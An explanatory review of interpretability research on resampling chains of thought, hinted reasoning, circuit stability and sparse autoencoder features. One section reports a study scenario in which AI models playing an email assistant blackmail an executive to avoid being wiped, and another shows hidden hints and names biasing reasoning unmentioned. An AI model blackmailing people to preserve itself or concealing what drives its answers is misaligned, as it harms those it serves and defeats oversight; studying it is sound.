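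According to *Global CoT Analysis*, most tools for looking inside a network focus on a single pass through it. In one pass, the same prompt gives the same probabilities, apart from rounding. A reasoning model makes hundreds or thousands of passes and picks a token at random after each, so the prompt determines only how likely each chain is. Nobody can list all the possible chains, but a researcher can restart the model from any point in a chain and see how it continues. In their slides for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, Macar and colleagues compare the sentences of a chain to the activations inside a single pass. On this view, a sentence is an intermediate result that a researcher can change to see what depends on it.

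### Resampling from a sentence

To test a sentence, the researchers keep everything before it, delete the sentence and the rest of the chain, and have the model write new continuations. *Thought Anchors*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, analyzes sentences rather than tokens because a chain usually has 10 to 30 times as many tokens as sentences.

Some continuations open with a sentence that means the same as the deleted one, so they don't show what happens without it. Macar and colleagues drop these and compare the remaining outcomes with the outcomes when the original sentence is in place. They call the difference counterfactual importance. For sentence $S_i$,

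$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\bigl[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\bigr]$$

Here $T_i$ is the new sentence, and $T_i \not\approx S_i$ means that it differs in meaning from the old one. $A'_{S_i}$ is the outcome after resampling, and $A_{S_i}$ is the outcome with the original sentence. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

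$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero if the distributions match. If a model blackmails someone in 50% of continuations with a particular sentence and 20% without it, the divergence is about 0.19, but if the figures are 50% and 47%, it is about 0.002.

This measure can miss the importance of an idea that the model comes back to. If a researcher deletes a sentence and the model writes much the same thing later, the outcome may not change, even if it depends heavily on the idea. Macar and colleagues therefore also measure resilience. Their program generates new continuations and looks for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If the match is close enough, the idea has survived a round, and the program resamples from the matching sentence. The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survives.

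A stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations in which the idea never returns:

$$\text{importance++}(S_i) = D_{KL}\bigl[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i: T_j \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\bigr]$$

The condition now covers the new sentence at position $i$ and every sentence after it. In both measures, two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is below the median.

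### Self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario from Lynch and colleagues (2025). The model plays Alex, an AI with access to email at a consulting firm. At 4:53 p.m., it reads that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is hiding an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose him. Their traces can include sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which make self-preservation look like the motive.

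The study used two Qwen models, a Llama model and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each model and generated 100 continuations from every sentence at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses into six types, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its role, such as assessing the situation, finding leverage or making a plan.

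Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance on the stricter measure was about 0.001 to 0.003. If the only possible outcomes were blackmail and no blackmail, at roughly even odds, this would be a change of two to four percentage points in the chance of blackmail. Planning sentences, such as one proposing an email that threatens to reveal the affair, stood out on the stricter measure, although all kinds of sentence looked about equally important on the simpler one.

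Planning would probably score highly even if the plans weren't what led the model to choose blackmail. The stricter measure keeps only continuations where the idea never appears, and a model can hardly send a threatening email without planning it at some point. If the model decides against blackmail for any reason, the continuation will contain neither the plan nor the threat, and the difference will count as an effect of the plan. The low score for self-preservation doesn't have this problem, because a model can easily blackmail someone without writing about survival.

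The low score has a different weakness. Two batches of 100 continuations drawn with the same even odds would show an average divergence of about 0.01 by chance alone. Values far below that probably come from pooling many continuations, or from points where nearly every continuation ended the same way, which left the sentence little to change. But a separate experiment points in the same direction, since the rate of blackmail barely changed when the researchers inserted self-preservation sentences at various points in the chains.

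In the conference abstract, Macar and colleagues conclude that such sentences are not a meaningful driver of blackmail. This seems right about the sentences, but deleting "My primary goal is survival" leaves the email about the wipe in the prompt, and the model can respond to that email without mentioning survival. The full paper is suitably careful, describing the result as a null finding rather than definitive evidence about whether current models act to preserve themselves.

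### Handwritten edits and resampled sentences

Lanham and colleagues, among others, tested chains of thought by writing mistakes into them. Macar and colleagues call an edit off-policy if the model would be unlikely to write it at that point, and on-policy if it plausibly could. To compare the two kinds of edit, they tried to deter models from blackmail and whistleblowing by inserting sentences that express doubt, ethical concern or a wish to pause.

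The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from another chain, by the same model or a different one. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers had the model generate many candidates for the next sentence and kept those with the intended meaning. Off-policy sentences usually had almost no effect on the final decision, while on-policy ones had much larger effects and some eliminated the behaviour.

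The researchers also checked what happened in the text immediately after the insertion:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, different chain | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
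| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

Models ignored resampled sentences less often, but in the blackmail scenario immediate changes of plan were only slightly more common. Something else must therefore explain the large difference in final decisions, such as changes of plan that last longer or go in a different direction.

Resampled sentences also tend to be more specific. In one example, the model wrote that only Kyle can start the wipe, and the handwritten insertion is "Actually, I'm not sure about this." There is nothing to be unsure about, and the model continues regardless. In another, the model wrote that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and the resampled insertion is "However, that's speculative." Part of the advantage of resampled sentences may be that the doubt they express fits the preceding text. Handwritten edits are still a poor test of whether a model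 relies on its chain of thought, since an edit can fail simply because it makes no sense in context.

The pattern didn't hold for maths problems, where 32.3% of resampled sentences had no immediate effect, compared with 9.2% of handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. If so, their objection to handwritten edits applies more to decisions than to calculations.

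### How settled a partial chain is

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, use resampling to follow a model's progress through a problem with a known answer. They define the potential of a partial chain as the probability that the model will get the right answer if it continues from there:

$$\text{pot}(c_{<t};x) = P(y = y^* \mid c_{<t},\,x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $c_{<t}$ is the chain so far, $y$ is the model's answer and $y^*$ is the right one. The estimate of the potential uses 128 continuations, so its standard error is at most 4.4 percentage points. A potential near 0 means that failure is almost certain, and one near 1 means that success is. At 0.5, both are equally likely.

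The steps that raise the potential aren't always the ones a reader would expect. In one competition problem, a woman walks nine kilometres at different speeds and stops at a coffee shop. A Qwen2.5 model sets up two equations and solves them for her speed, which most people would consider the hard part, but the potential rises only a little. It rises much more when the model uses the speed to find the time in the shop and then adds up the total. In another chain, from Qwen3-0.6B, the potential stays flat almost until the end, then jumps when the model guesses the correct answer, 80, even though it writes that its reasoning doesn't support that number.

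A model may still need the steps in a stretch where the potential is flat. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a long multiplication that a model can always do correctly but still has to do. Resampling reproduces the step every time, so the step doesn't change the potential.

They also prove that the average potential never falls along chains that end correctly. This is because the average includes only the chains that succeed. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success at the start. Half of its chains open with a good step, which raises the chance to 80%, and half open with a bad one, which lowers it to 20%. Over all chains, the average is still 50%. But four-fifths of the successful chains opened with the good step, so their average potential is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%, or 68%. The other fifth fell to 20% and recovered, so the potential of a successful chain can fall along the way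 even though the average rises. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, only 15% to 45% of correct chains had a steadily rising potential, depending on the model.

A chain can contain the right answer while the outcome is still far from settled. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) took 379 partial chains in which a small model already had the correct answer, and generated four new continuations from each. All four kept the answer in 348 cases. Twelve of the original chains had gone on to end wrong. New continuations from those 12 points kept the answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the others. The two rates should have been about the same if the original errors were accidents, so the model was already more likely to lose the answer at those 12 points, even though the text up to there gave it just as the other chains did.

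*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether the model can give the right answer at some point in the chain from whether its answer stays right at every later point. The two properties differ in this example. Even the stricter one concerns a single chain, which may have stayed right by luck. Generating new continuations is a better check, and it can be useful when nobody knows the right answer. The method in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts a finished chain partway through and regenerates the rest. The original answer comes back more often if it was correct, so an answer that comes back deserves more trust.

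### Moving a hinted chain to a prompt without the hint

Mention rates measure how often chains of thought leave out a hint, but they don't show how an unmentioned hint influences the answer. To study this, Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model multiple-choice questions, with and without a note that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. The model answered each version 100 times. The researchers chose 40 questions where the note raised the share of answers choosing that wrong option by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they hand-picked one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the professor.

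They then removed the note from the prompt, pasted in the first sentence of the chain, and had the model continue 100 times. They did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. Because the note was gone, only the pasted text could draw the model towards the hinted answer.

The hinted answer became more common as the model received more of the chain. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". In their account, the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the prompt included the hint. A monitor that looks for one false sentence could miss this influence, because every sentence might look reasonable.

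They contrast nudging with post-hoc rationalisation, where a model settles on its answer first and then produces an argument for it. The experiment doesn't separate the two very well, because the model that continues the chain isn't given the hint and has only the argument so far to go on. Even if the original model had settled on its answer from the start, the continuing model might shift towards that answer only gradually, as the argument built up.

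All 40 chains were selected for ending in the hinted answer, and selecting chains this way makes the probability of that answer tend to rise along the way, as it does with correct answers. A chain written without a hint that reached the same wrong answer would probably show a rise too, so comparing the two kinds of chain would show how much of the pattern is due to the hint. The transplant is still good evidence that the text carries at least part of the hint's effect. Such hints also fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, which supports the case for nudging because it would be odd if models simply adopted the professor's answer and defended it.

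### Swapping chains between models

If a chain of thought affects a model's answer through its text, the same text should affect other models' answers too. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave each of seven reasoning models the chains written by all seven, including its own, for a total of 49 pairings. One of their three tasks, MNLI, asks whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, often with some disagreement among them, so the researchers could measure both accuracy and how closely a model's probabilities for the options matched the split among people.

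They used analysis of variance, which divides the differences among the 49 results into a part that depends on who wrote the chain and a part that depends on who read it. If every reader scored 60% with one model's chains and 70% with another's, all the variance would belong to the chain. They also cut the chains into ten segments to see when each influence took hold. These are the results for MNLI, with the small unexplained remainder left out:

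| Share of the chain supplied | Accuracy: due to chain | Accuracy: due to reader | Match with people's split: due to chain | Match with people's split: due to reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| 50% | 4.3% | 85.2% | 4.2% | 89.3% |
| 80% | 38.3% | 44.1% | 7.0% | 86.4% |
| 90% | 65.2% | 22.4% | 8.5% | 84.3% |
| All | 99.5% | 0.1% | 8.7% | 83.3% |

The text accounts for over 99% of the variance in final accuracy, but that variance is fairly small, since the seven models scored between 61% and 69% on this task with their own chains. Much of the text's influence also comes from its last tenth. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because chains usually end by stating their conclusion. A model that reads "so the answer is neutral" can repeat that answer regardless of how it interprets the earlier steps. The 99% figure therefore shows that models adopt a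 chain's conclusion, which is weak evidence that the earlier steps describe how the first model reached it.

The model reading the chain still largely determines how probability is spread over the options. Two models with the same chain and the same answer can assign different probabilities to the alternatives, and little of this difference is visible in the chain.

### Different explanations that can each be right

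If two runs diverge at the third sentence, they perform different computations from then on. Their explanations can therefore disagree even if each is faithful to its own run.

Suppose a model screens the same CV 100 times. In 60 runs it calls the candidate too senior, and 54 of those runs end in rejection. In the other 40 it focuses on his technical skills, and only 6 end in rejection. The reasons vary with the decisions. If resampling confirms that the remark about seniority causes rejections, this variation shows what the decision depends on. A researcher who reports only the average rejection rate of 60%, treating the changing reasons as noise, would miss this.

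Macar and colleagues tried a real version of this with Qwen3-8B, asking it to decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. They chose eight CVs on which the model's answers varied (it said yes 46% of the time on average) and gave each CV four names typical of Black or White men or women. They collected 500 chains for each combination and resampled once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and calculated how much each group changed the chance of a yes.

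In all eight CVs, a sentence like "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" increased the chance of a yes, by between 1 and 8 percentage points. The researchers think it works as a reminder that an interview is a lower bar than a job. "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect, even though 99% of the chains that contained it ended in a no, because the earlier text had already settled the decision. Without resampling, a reason that only correlates with a decision can therefore look like its cause.

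Some effects are hard to interpret even then. The paper lists overqualification as a common reason for rejection, but the sentence "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised the chance of a yes in four of the CVs. This may be because the measure compares a sentence with what the model would otherwise have written. A tentative "maybe" could help a candidate if the likely alternative was a firm statement that he was too senior.

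The variation across chains also revealed an effect of the name, which the chains almost never mentioned. Sentences that were more common for Black women than for White men tended to have a different effect on the decision, with a correlation of 0.25. In a separate statistical model that didn't use resampling, the choice of sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect. That figure may be too high if some sentences only state a decision the model has already made. Still, a reader with one chain would see an ordinary remark about seniority or skills, and could connect it to the name only by comparing many chains.

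Faithfulness tests often rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, which holds that two models give the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that nondeterminism undermines this assumption, because one model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt. They conclude that researchers shouldn't treat a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness.

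The assumption can fail in two ways for two runs of the same model. The runs may give different answers after the same trace, if random sampling picks a less likely letter at the end. They may also reach the same answer by different reasoning, as with the two arguments about 91. So an explanation isn't necessarily unfaithful just because another run explained the same answer differently.

This argument doesn't excuse every inconsistency, because two explanations that could each be faithful might both be unfaithful. The model could be picking a justification at random for an answer it was always going to give. Resampling can help tell these cases apart when the answers vary. If the chance of rejection changes after the model mentions seniority, that part of the text affects the answer. If the model answers no whichever argument it writes, as it probably does with 91, every sentence will have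 an importance near zero. The arguments might then have no effect on the answer, or each might be enough to lead to it, and the final answers can't show which.

### What resampling leaves open

The method takes a lot of computation. If a trace has 50 sentences, 20 traces with 100 continuations per sentence require 100,000 continuations, for one model in one scenario. Macar and colleagues think the method suits later analysis better than monitoring a model as it works, although they expect that choosing positions carefully could reduce the computation. Their results also come from a few prompts, so self-preservation might matter more in situations other than blackmail.

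Resilience and both kinds of importance depend on when two sentences count as having the same meaning. The median is a convenient threshold, but it splits the comparisons in half even if most of them are paraphrases or most are unrelated. Negation also barely changes an embedding, so the program might treat "I should threaten Kyle" and "I shouldn't threaten Kyle" as the same idea. The program looks for the best match anywhere in a continuation, so an idea near the start of a long chain has more chances to reappear than one near the end. Repeating the analysis with several thresholds and another encoder would show whether the ranking of sentence types stays the same.

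Effects measured across many runs don't identify what caused the outcome of any one run. Suppose a remark about seniority raises the number of rejections from 40 to 60 in every 100 runs. If the remark never turns a rejection into an acceptance, it made the difference in 20 of the 60 rejections, and the other 40 would have happened anyway. But if it also leads to acceptance in some runs that would otherwise have ended in rejection, it made the difference in more than 20 of the 60, and possibly in all of them. The two rates are the same in either case, so more resampling won't show whether the remark in a particular rejected candidate's transcript caused the rejection.

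## Repeating analyses of a model's internals

Resampling can't always show whether a remark in a trace caused that run's decision, so a researcher may look inside the network instead. An analysis of this kind produced the evidence against Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds 36 and 59. Such evidence seems more direct than anything in the text, but the procedure behind it has its own data, settings and random seeds, so repeating it may give a different result.

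Most of these analyses produce circuits, features or attribution scores. A circuit is a small subnetwork that researchers think is responsible for one behaviour. Features are the many components into which a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, splits a model's activations. Only a few features are active at a time. Attribution scores rate how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

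### Circuits from slightly different data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when researchers change the data or the method. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three simple tasks. In the Greater-Than task, the model reads a year and has to continue with a later one. The other two tasks are choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and identifying the indirect object in a short story.

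A circuit search treats the network as a graph whose edges carry values from one component to another. It uses pairs of prompts, such as one about a war that began in 1732 and one about a war that began in 1701. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt but replaces the value on one edge with the value that edge had for the second prompt. The edge's score is the resulting change in the output:

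$$S(e,x,x') = Y\bigl(x, M_e(x')\bigr) - Y\bigl(x, M_e(x)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts, $M_e(x)$ is the value on edge $e$ for prompt $x$, and $Y$ is a measure of the output, such as the extra probability the model gives to valid years. The researcher combines the scores over many pairs of prompts and keeps the edges with the largest effects.

The exact calculation needs separate runs for every edge and every pair, so researchers usually take a shortcut called edge attribution patching. It multiplies the change in the edge's value by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that value. This is accurate only if the output changes linearly with the value.

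In GPT-2 small, the exact scores for an edge had a standard deviation of about half their mean across pairs of prompts. With the shortcut, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Méloux and colleagues describe both as instability, but the exact score for a given pair involves no randomness, so the variation across pairs shows that an edge matters more for some prompts than for others. Averaging also greatly reduces the uncertainty. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 pairs has a standard error of only 10% of the mean. Much of the instability probably comes from the final selection of edges, where a small change in an average can move an edge across the cut-off.

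To see how much the selection changes, the researchers drew 100 new datasets from the original one by picking pairs at random with repeats allowed, a procedure called bootstrap resampling. They found a circuit from each dataset and compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, which works like word overlap but counts edges instead of words:

$$J(E_1,E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

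Two circuits that have 20 edges each and share 14 of them have an index of 14/26, or 0.54. The researchers also recorded the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

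Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to the choice of sample. The table is weak evidence for this because they didn't paraphrase the verb task, so the rows cover different tasks. A bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing a new dataset of the same size, so it is odd that new datasets gave much more similar circuits than resampling did. The new datasets may have differed in size or variety.

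The index can also be low when the circuits share a stable core of important edges. Suppose the 8 most important edges appear in every circuit, and another 20 near the cut-off each appear in half of them. Two circuits will then share about 13 of 23 distinct edges, an index of 0.57. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that weighting edges by importance might reveal such a core. Counting how often each edge appears across the 100 circuits would be a simple way to look for it.

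### Circuits from different methods

Circuits changed even more when the researchers kept the data the same and varied the method. The table shows seven circuits for the Greater-Than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The methods differ in where they calculate the gradient, how they combine an edge's scores, and what value they put on the edge. The 28-edge circuit is the baseline for comparison, and the numbers of shared edges are calculated from the circuit sizes and the Jaccard index.

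| Gradient calculated at | Scores combined by | Replacement value | Edges | Shared edges | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps between the two prompts | Sum | Average | 28 | 28 | 1.000 | 0.19 |
| Steps between the two prompts | Sum | Second prompt | 16 | 16 | 0.571 | 0.20 |
| Steps between the two prompts | Median | Second prompt | 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 0.20 |
| Steps between the two prompts | Sum | Average at that position | 33 | 14 | 0.298 | 0.41 |
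| Steps between internal activations | Sum | Second prompt | 17 | 4 | 0.098 | 0.20 |
| The two prompts only | Sum | Second prompt | 16 | 13 | 0.419 | 0.20 |
| One prompt only | Sum | Second prompt | 23 | 15 | 0.417 | 0.20 |

The second circuit lies inside the first, so its index of 0.571 reflects only a difference in size. The third circuit's disagreement with the second is real, because at most 3 of its 10 edges can appear there, although the two methods differ only in using the median instead of the sum. An edge that matters a lot for a few prompts can have a large sum and a median near zero, so the two methods may be measuring different things. Under Li and Ni's rule for deciding what to average over, the choice between them is a protocol, and researchers should state it when they make a claim about the circuit.

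Six of the seven circuits have almost the same error, so error gives no reason to prefer one of the six over another. On the other two tasks, all seven methods had errors of 69% to 82%. A circuit that disagrees with the model on most prompts when run on its own is a poor account of the behaviour, even if repeating the analysis finds the same edges.

In another experiment, the researchers added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of using a second prompt. The circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and their overlap varied most at an intermediate noise level.

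Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, justify their settings, and show what happens when they change the replacement value. They tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which none of the three averages in their study reaches. They tested one family of search methods on simple tasks, so circuits for longer reasoning could be more or less stable.

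### Features that differ between training seeds

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector $h$ as a sum of directions:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i\,e_i$$

Each direction $e_i$ is a feature, $z_i$ is how strongly it is active, and $b$ is a constant. Training makes the sum close to $h$ while keeping most of the $z_i$ at zero. Researchers then read texts that activate a feature and describe what the texts have in common, such as percent signs or adverbs of frequency. A safety researcher might look for a feature that is active when a model relies on a user's suggestion.

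Training starts from random numbers, so two autoencoders for the same model may learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed. Feature 12 in one autoencoder has no special connection to feature 12 in another, so they first matched the features using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity.

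An autoencoder stores two vectors for each feature, an encoder vector for detecting it and a decoder vector for rebuilding the activation. Paulo and Belrose matched the features once with each kind of vector. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold allows matched vectors to be up to about 46 degrees apart, but unrelated vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually almost at right angles.

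Two autoencoders trained on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, each with 32,768 features, shared only 42% of their features. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia. About 35% of the features in one autoencoder had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 58% chance of being missing from each, only about 1% would have been missing from all eight. Some features must therefore be much more repeatable than others.

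A feature that only one of the two autoencoders learned can still be meaningful. One such feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description correctly predicted most of the texts that activated it. A researcher who trained only the other autoencoder would have missed this feature.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another autoencoder. They counted a feature as reappearing if any decoder vector in the other autoencoder had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52% of features reappeared at least 95% of the time, and about 10% reappeared at most 5% of the time.

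Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number made up for the unstable features being active less often. Descriptions of unstable features were more often about word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, and GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

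The size of the autoencoder affects these figures. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reported that 91.8% of features matched with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. The largest autoencoder also allowed twice as many features to be active at once. Paulo and Belrose found that this reduces overlap, so size may not explain the whole drop.

Longer training reduced instability in both seed studies but didn't eliminate it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

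### Consistency as a goal

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that researchers should measure repeatability routinely and choose training methods that improve it. Their proposed score is the average similarity of matched features in two autoencoders:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\cos(a_i,\,a'_{\pi(i)})\bigr|$$

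Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the features of the two autoencoders, and $\pi$ is a one-to-one matching. The score reached 0.80 for TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ largest feature activations for each token. This score is an average similarity, so it can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which is a share of features. If 60% of features had a match with a similarity of 0.98 and the rest had one of 0.53, the average would be 0.80, but 40% of the features would still fall below the usual cut-off. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports average similarity, the share above 0.7 and Paulo and Belrose's stricter share together, which avoids confusing averages with shares.

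Song and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 16 known features, where the average similarity to the true features was 0.97 for TopK autoencoders and 0.63 for standard ones. On real models, though, Paulo and Belrose found that standard autoencoders, which penalise activity instead of fixing the number of active features, were more repeatable than TopK ones. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, only 0.3% to 0.6% of the standard autoencoders' features were unstable. However, standard autoencoders rebuilt the activations less accurately than TopK ones at similar levels of sparsity.

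A high score can also result from two autoencoders starting out alike. Paulo and Belrose discuss an earlier study that matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. The team that made the autoencoders told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder had started from the same random seed, which may have helped the features match.

### Noise, arbitrary coordinates and equally good explanations

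The need to match features before comparing them is one case of a wider problem, which is that two networks can store the same information in different coordinates. Comparing them number by number then makes them look unrelated. A map of a town and a copy turned by 90 degrees show the same streets, but a building's distance from the left edge of one map doesn't predict its distance from the left edge of the other. The distances agree once the copy is turned back.

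Li and Ni measured the size of this effect in ResNet-18, an image classifier. They trained the network with different seeds and recorded the activations just before its final layer for each test image. The reliability of each dimension across seeds was 0.003, which would usually suggest that the activations were almost pure noise.

They next looked for the rotation or reflection that best lined up the activations from two seeds. If the rows of $A$ and $B$ are the activations for the same images, the method, called orthogonal Procrustes alignment, solves

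$$\min_Q \lVert AQ - B\rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad Q^{\top}Q = I$$

where the condition on $Q$ keeps all distances between images the same. Li and Ni found $Q$ with half of the test images and calculated reliability on the other half, because a rotation in many dimensions can fit chance resemblances. Reliability rose to 0.813. Nearly all the apparent instability had come from arbitrary coordinates. Averaging the unaligned activations over more seeds would not have fixed this, because it would have mixed together dimensions with different meanings. A researcher could also avoid the problem by comparing the distances between images, which don't depend on the coordinates.

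Feature matching deals with arbitrary order in much the same way, but many features still have no partner. Some of the remaining differences may be noise. Others may arise because several explanations fit the activations equally well, which researchers call non-identifiability. More data of the same kind can reduce the noise but cannot decide between those explanations.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model translating into Spanish has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that in the available texts all doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that is active for every doctor is also active for every man. A researcher might conclude that the model infers gender from profession, or that the neuron represents gender. A million more such texts would support both conclusions, but a text about a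 male nurse could distinguish between them.

Features can be ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose an autoencoder has directions $e_1$ and $e_2$, and a third direction $e_3$ that equals their sum. An activation of $e_1 + e_2$ could mean that features 1 and 2 are active or that feature 3 is. Song and colleagues use a requirement that rules this out, called the spark condition. No two different combinations of at most $k$ active features may give the same activation:

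$$Af = Af' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f'$$

Here $A$ contains the directions, and $f$ and $f'$ list how strongly the features are active. Given enough suitable data and perfect reconstruction, two autoencoders that meet this condition must learn the same features, apart from their order and scale. Real autoencoders don't reconstruct activations perfectly (TopK explained about 89% of the variance in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting), so the theorem can't guarantee that their features will repeat.

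Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the ambiguity accounts for many unstable features. In a test with artificial data, they placed 20 of 100 true features in a single plane. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so these features violate the spark condition. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly under every seed, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time because different seeds split up the plane in different ways.

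GPT-2's unstable features showed a similar pattern. The individual directions rarely reappeared under a different seed, but the region they covered closely matched across seeds. This region is much larger than a plane, with an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole activation space, so its reappearance is little evidence about any particular feature. It is still evidence that the unstable features aren't just noise, though Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that some may have other causes.

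Circuits have the same difficulty. Méloux and colleagues distinguish non-identifiability, which would remain with unlimited data, from the instability they measured, which can also come from small samples and approximations. Their seven Greater-Than circuits are consistent with non-identifiability, because several have the same error but share few edges. The circuits could still fail on different prompts, in which case further tests might show that one is better.

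### Attribution scores and retrained models

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) studied how stable interpretations are for ordinary tables of data in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* For each method and dataset, they repeated the analysis 100 times with different random splits into training and test data. They then compared the features (columns of the table, such as age or income) that each method ranked as most important.

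One of their measures, average overlap, gives extra weight to the top of the ranking. It averages the share of features that two rankings have in common at each depth (the top one, top two, top three and so on). If one ranking is age, income, postcode and the other is income, age, postcode, the overlaps at depths 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1 and 1, so the average is 0.67. On a DNA dataset, one method scored above 0.9 and all the others below 0.3.

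Interpretations were less stable than predictions, and more accurate models didn't generally have more stable interpretations. Different methods also gave different rankings for the same data. Non-identifiability could produce this pattern. For example, if a table lists height in both centimetres and inches, a model can make the same predictions from either column, but its importance scores may change completely from one training run to the next.

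Consistent results weren't necessarily correct either. On one breast cancer dataset, the methods that group similar cases were moderately consistent, but their groups were unrelated to the known categories.

In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert trained 200 copies of CamemBERT, a French language model, to tell news reports from opinion pieces, changing only the random seed. They kept the 100 most accurate copies, whose accuracies didn't differ significantly, and compared the scores each copy gave to individual words in texts that all 100 classified the same way. They computed these scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network.

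The scores varied between copies, and they varied more when the researchers had trained more of the model. When they trained only the final classifier, just 10 words in one short text ranked among the seven highest-scoring for at least one of the 100 copies. When they trained the whole model, most of the text's words did.

This variation may come from differences between the models rather than a fault in the scoring. Each seed produces a different model, and two models can reach the same verdict by relying on different words. Testing the scoring method itself would require keeping the model fixed and varying the parts of the method that involve chance, though layer-wise relevance propagation may have no such parts.

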